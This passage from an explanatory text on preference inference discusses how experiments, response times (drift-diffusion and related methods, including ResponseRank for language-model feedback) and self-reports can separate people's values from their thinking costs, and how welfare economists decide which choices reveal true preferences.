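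It is often unclear whether an intervention works through costs or values. Felso describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues (2023) in which Mouselab players who answered questions that prompted them to reflect used more far-sighted strategies than a control group. Felso counts this as an intervention on value, because reflection may help people see that planning is worthwhile. But reflection may also have made planning easier by helping the players find a better method.

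Changing the stakes can fail because people don't believe the change. Felso points out that online participants may assume that bonuses are random or the same for everyone. Doubling the amounts on the screen would not double what those participants expected to earn. If they planned no more than before, the analyst might wrongly infer a high thinking cost.

People also adapt. After a year of being given finished plans, the traveller may know the routes well enough to plan easily by himself, or he may have discovered that he likes long journeys. The analyst can withdraw the help and see whether he returns to his earlier behaviour. If he keeps travelling, he has learned something, but the analyst can't tell from his choices alone whether planning became easier or his values changed. Felso varied the order of the rounds with and without waits and found little effect on her estimates. This suggests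 that adaptation over a few minutes is not a serious problem, but it is weak evidence about adaptation over a year.

The analyst can reduce several of these risks by lowering the same cost in two ways. A friend's plan and a booking app would probably have different effects on the traveller's mood, attention and enjoyment of the trip. If his choices imply a dislike of 2 with either kind of help, side effects are less likely to explain the result than if his choices imply 2 with the friend's plan and 4 with the app.

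## Evidence about values other than choices

The experiments in the last section change the conditions of a choice, but the analyst still infers values from what people choose. The time people take to choose and what they report about themselves are also evidence about their values.

### What response times add

People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. The *drift-diffusion model* explains this by assuming that a person gathers noisy evidence about which option is better and chooses once the evidence reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster. A more cautious person has a higher threshold, and so makes fewer mistakes but takes longer.

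Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give formulas for the choices and times that the model predicts. Let v be the strength of preference and b the threshold, and let the noise have a standard size of 1. The chance p of choosing the better option and the average time are then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average time = (b/v) · (2p − 1)

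Two people can make the same choices for different reasons:

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference, v | 1 | 0.5 |
| Threshold, b | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of choosing the better option | 88% | 88% |
| Average time | 0.76 | 3.05 |

An analyst who sees only the choices can work out only b times v, which is 1 for both people. Dividing 2p − 1 by the average time gives v/b, which is 1 for the first person and 0.25 for the second. From the product and the ratio together, the analyst can tell that the second person's preference is half as strong as the first's and their threshold is twice as high.

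The threshold plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model, so response times can separate β from the size of the rewards, which choices alone cannot do. This helps an analyst compare how much two people care about something. But the calculation assumes both people have the same amount of noise. Someone with a strength of 1, a threshold of 4 and twice the noise would match the second person exactly in choices and response times.

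Response times are less useful for identifying planning costs. In both worlds of the travel example, the traveller accepts a two-hour trip of quality 3 on 27 percent of occasions, and with a threshold of 1 his average response time is 0.92. The times match because v measures the trip's whole advantage over staying at home, after subtracting any planning cost. The model therefore cannot separate his dislike of the journey from his reluctance to plan it, although it can separate the strength of his preference from his caution.

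### Estimates from real response times

Echenique and colleagues applied the drift-diffusion model to 100 people who chose repeatedly between some money now and 10 dollars later. They fitted the model to each person's first 100 choices and predicted the remaining 40 or so. The model mispredicted 6.3 percent of these when fitted to both choices and response times, and 7.5 percent when fitted to choices alone, a difference of about half a choice per person.

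Using the times also made almost 90 percent of people look more patient, as measured by the weight they give to delay relative to money. The researchers consider these estimates more credible because the model predicts better. But if people followed the model exactly, the estimates with and without the times would match, given enough data. A shift in the same direction for nearly everyone suggests that the model misdescribes how people decide, although the small number of choices per person may explain some of the shift.

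The model fit people's times imperfectly. About 95 percent of the times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted average, but only about 70 to 85 percent should have if the model were right. People's times therefore varied less than the model predicted.

Response times made less difference in a much larger comparison. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) fitted a drift-diffusion model to 14 datasets of choices between gambles, with 1,388 participants and almost 200,000 choices. The inferred preferences were similar with and without response times, with agreement scores of 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model fitted reasonably well when people chose between two complex gambles, but poorly when they had to accept or reject a single offer, as the traveller does.

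### Recovering preferences with fewer assumptions

An analyst can also use response times without assuming a drift-diffusion process. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) starts from the problem that, when choices are noisy, someone can choose one option most of the time and still prefer the other on average.

A 2018 version of *Time Will Tell* describes a person who chooses between 1 dollar for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 dollars, and whose attitude to risk varies from day to day. They take the certain dollar 60 percent of the time. But when they favour the gamble, they sometimes do so very strongly, so its average value to them is slightly higher than that of the certain dollar. An analyst who assumes that the noise is symmetric will conclude that the person prefers the certain dollar.

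Response times can prevent this mistake if stronger preferences always lead to faster choices and this relation is the same for both options. In the example, the fastest fifth of the person's choices would be for the gamble, so the analyst could see that the noise was lopsided.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. Suppose that, whatever time limit the analyst picks, the person has chosen x within that limit at least as often as y. Then x must be worth at least as much to them on average, whatever the shape of the noise:

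p(x) · F(t | x) ≥ p(y) · F(t | y) for every t

Here p(x) is the share of choices in favour of x, and F(t | x) is the share of those choices made by time t. In the gamble example, neither option passes the test, so the analyst draws no conclusion instead of a wrong one. The method can therefore leave many preferences undecided. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024), in *Time is Knowledge*, report that in one dataset the method settled just over 60 percent of the cases where people had chosen inconsistently.

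If the analyst assumes symmetric noise, response times can also reveal preferences between options that a person has never compared. Suppose someone compares options a and b with the same third option many times, choosing a in 80 percent of its comparisons and b in 90 percent. Within 2 seconds, they have chosen a in half of all its comparisons, while b takes 3 seconds to reach half. The analyst infers that the person prefers a, even though they choose b more often, because the noise can differ between pairs of options and the halfway time is a better guide to the average strength of preference.

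Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, report that this approach correctly predicted 81 percent of new choices between snacks. They then tested it on two datasets of choices between gambles, where it predicted 76 and 72 percent correctly, compared with 60 and 59 percent for the best standard method. The advantage disappeared when they also assumed that noise has the same shape for every pair, which let them predict exact choice frequencies.

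These gains are large and more informative than a better fit to old choices, because the method had to rank options that people had not yet compared. But the researchers still scored it on how accurately it predicted choices, not on whether it recovered people's values.

### Response times outside the laboratory

Many language models learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, and each pair usually gets only a few judgments. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore assume only that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar cases, such as one person's judgments. Their method ranks the choices in each group by speed, then looks for rewards that differ more between the two answers when the choice was faster. When each group contains only one person's judgments, differences in reading speed between people don't affect the rankings.

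In simulations with known rewards, the method matched the accuracy of a choice-only method using 61 to 83 percent as much data. It did worse on real judgments from 227 crowdworkers, where response times were not a useful sign of preference strength. The researchers suggest that this was because the workers spent much of the recorded time rating the answers and explaining their choices.

Treating a preference as stronger when more of the four judges shared it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Agreement is not the same as strength, though, since four people may all slightly prefer the same answer. Asking the workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

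Researchers can also record where people look. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, tracked the eyes of 30 people choosing between mobile phone contracts. They assumed that people look longer at the features that matter more to them, and report that adding response times and gaze data brought the inferred preferences closer to people's actual ones. But people may also look longer at a feature, such as the cancellation terms, because it is confusing.

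### Thinking time also depends on thinking costs

The main objection to all these methods is that people decide how long to think. Someone who finds thinking tiring should save it for important decisions, where they may also have the strongest preferences.

Suppose a woman chooses a flat and then a sandwich. Her strength of preference is 1 for the flat and 0.5 for the sandwich, and she uses a threshold of 2 for the flat and 1 for the sandwich. She takes 1.93 units of time to choose the flat and 0.92 to choose the sandwich. An analyst who assumes that faster choices reveal stronger preferences would wrongly conclude that she cares more about the sandwich.

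Some decisions are also easier than others, whatever is at stake. Benkert and colleagues repeat an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky. People choose instantly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, even though the options differ by only a dollar, but they may take a long time to choose between Paris and Rome.

Each method deals with the objection by assuming that something stays constant:

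| Method | What stays constant | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Echenique and colleagues | A person's threshold, across all choices | The person thinks longer when more is at stake |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | The relation between strength and speed, for both options | One option is easier to evaluate |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | The order of speeds and strengths, within a group | The group mixes easy and difficult comparisons |

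These assumptions are reasonable for a hundred similar choices in a laboratory. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that their test still gives the right answer if the threshold falls while a person deliberates, as it might for someone growing tired of a decision. Benkert and colleagues suggest dividing each response time by the time the same person takes to answer a simple question. This corrects for slow readers, but not for people who are unusually confused by the question being studied.

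If the woman could make the same decision about a flat many times, the analyst could estimate a separate threshold for it from her choices and response times. But people make most important decisions only a few times. For those, the analyst has to assume how thinking costs affect the threshold before using response times to learn about values.

### What people say about themselves

Researchers can also check a cost-augmented model by asking people about their planning. In her third experiment, Felso had 710 people play 40 rounds of the Mouselab task and then complete questionnaires on planning, impulsiveness, regret, life satisfaction and psychiatric symptoms. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong.

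Felso tested whether the five cost weights and the noise parameter explained differences between people on each of 15 measures, beyond what demographics and a test of cognitive ability explained. None of the results was statistically significant. The table shows the extra variation the six parameters explained, as a percentage of the variation left unexplained.

| Measure | Extra variation explained |
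|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 2.5% |
| Consideration of future consequences | 1.8% |
| Future orientation | 1.4% |
| Propensity to plan | 1.0% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.5% |

Six meaningless parameters would explain about 0.9 percent by chance in a sample of this size. The study had a 97 percent chance of detecting an effect of 5 percent, so it probably didn't miss a large relationship, but it could easily have missed a small one. In exploratory analyses, Felso found several small correlations that other researchers would need to confirm with new participants.

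One explanation is that the cost weights are poor measures of individual differences. At least half of the players had an estimated depth weight of zero, so this weight could not distinguish among those players. Nobody has tested whether a person's weights stay the same from month to month.

Imprecise estimates alone probably don't explain the result. In Felso's simulations, true and estimated depth weights had a correlation of 0.77. The questionnaire on future consequences has a reliability of 0.84. If the true correlation between depth weights and the trait the questionnaire measures were 0.3, these errors would reduce it to about 0.3 × 0.77 × √0.84 = 0.21. That corresponds to an effect of almost 5 percent, which the study would probably have detected. But the estimates are probably less accurate for real people than in the simulations.

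The problem may lie in the questionnaires instead. Felso notes that people may want to look organized, or may not know how much they plan. The questionnaires also measure something different from a planning cost. One includes a question about whether people consult their planner to see how much time they have left. Someone who finds planning exhausting may rely on a planner for that reason, and someone with a complicated job may plan constantly despite a high planning cost.

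The most likely explanation is that planning costs in the game don't carry over to everyday life, because clicking on a spider's web for an hour is very different from arranging a pension. The Cognitive Reflection Test came closest to a significant result, and Felso points to other research in which laboratory tasks were more closely related to each other than to questionnaires. In a further exploratory analysis, a simple count of the clicks at each step of the web did significantly predict scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

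Felso's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Having people play the game twice, a few months apart, would test whether the weights are stable. Comparing questionnaire answers with records of behaviour, such as how late people book their travel, would test whether the answers are accurate. If the weights were stable and the answers accurate, the remaining explanation would be that the weights do not transfer outside the game. For now, an analyst who wants to use cost weights from the game to interpret someone's insurance choices should assume that they do not transfer.

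The study also tested only the costs. To check the inferred values, an analyst would have to ask people what they care about, and the answers can be hard to interpret. Benkert and colleagues discuss an example from happiness research. Reported happiness rises more slowly at higher incomes. This may be because extra money adds less happiness for richer people, or because people become reluctant to give ever higher scores. Inferring happiness from these scores requires a rule for how people answer questions, just as inverse planning requires a model of how people think. Using response times from a survey, Benkert and colleagues found that the data were consistent with the first explanation, and they rejected the idea that extra money adds more happiness for richer people.

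The most useful question to ask Ana would be whether she would want the cheaper contract if somebody else did all the comparing. Her answer would not be conclusive, since people often misjudge what they would do, but it would be informative, because a customer who stays out of loyalty has reason to answer differently from one who stays because comparing contracts is tiring.

### What counts as a person's true values

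All these checks compare an inferred value with other evidence of what the person values. In the laboratory, experimenters can partly determine what participants value by paying them for outcomes. In Felso's questionnaire study, each game point was worth £0.002, so a location with 48 points was worth about 10 pence. A model that inferred that players wanted to lose points would almost certainly be wrong.

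But even here the experimenter knows only which outcomes earn more, not how much the money matters to each player compared with time, boredom or curiosity. Players took about an hour to finish the game, and some may have cared more about finishing early than about another 10 pence.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells researchers what a person's values are. Welfare economists, who study how to judge whether a policy makes people better off, have proposed giving some choices more weight than others. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel suggest that if a person consistently chooses one option over another under all relevant conditions, the analyst should treat that option as better for them. If the person's choices conflict, the analyst should leave the question open unless there is a good reason to disregard some of those choices, such as the person having misunderstood the options.

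Suppose Ana keeps her old contract when she has to compare the alternatives herself, but switches to a cheaper one when an assistant compares them for her. Under the cautious rule, neither contract is clearly better. An analyst who disregards choices made when comparing was too much work will conclude that the cheaper contract is better for her.

Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck start with people whose choices do not depend on how the options are presented. Suppose 80 percent of a firm's employees join a pension plan if the firm enrols them automatically, and 30 percent join if they have to sign up. If no one rejects an option because it is the default, then 30 percent would join either way, 20 percent would never join, and the other 50 percent follow the default. Among the employees in the first two groups, who choose consistently, 60 percent want the plan.

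That 60 percent may not apply to everyone, because the people who follow the default may have different values. They may be younger, or have less money to spare. Without further assumptions, the share of all employees who want the plan could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent.

Benkert and colleagues use response times to narrow this range. They assume that the two ways of presenting a choice push an undecided person equally hard in opposite directions. They tested the method on an experiment that also included a neutral presentation, and it very accurately predicted what people chose under that presentation. This is some of the best evidence that response times can reveal preferences hidden by a default.

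The researchers treated the choices people made under the neutral presentation as the correct answer. But as with the forced choice of health insurance, people have to think even without a default, and some may choose carelessly to get it over with. Treating the neutral-presentation choices as true preferences is still a judgment about which conditions reveal what a person really wants.

The same objection applies to giving more weight to choices made with good information and little effort. These conditions often conflict. Comparing 40 insurance plans in full is informative but exhausting, and replacing the comparison with a single recommendation saves effort by leaving out most of the information. The analyst has to decide how to weigh information against effort, and can't use the person's choices to do so without first deciding which choices to count.

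Making a choice easier can also lead a person to overlook something they value. When an assistant gives Ana a table of prices, she may forget the engineer who came out on a Sunday to repair her line. She might remember him if she had to phone the company herself. The table would then make her choice easier without making it a better guide to what she cares about.

Some standards are still better than others. Few people would object to disregarding a choice that Ana made because she misread a price. It is harder to decide whether to count a choice she made when she understood everything but was tired. An analyst can say which choices counted and why, and check whether another reasonable standard would lead to different advice. If it would, the assistant could ask Ana whether to follow the choices she makes when tired or when rested. But she might answer differently on a tired evening than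 on a free morning, and the assistant would again have to decide which answer to follow.
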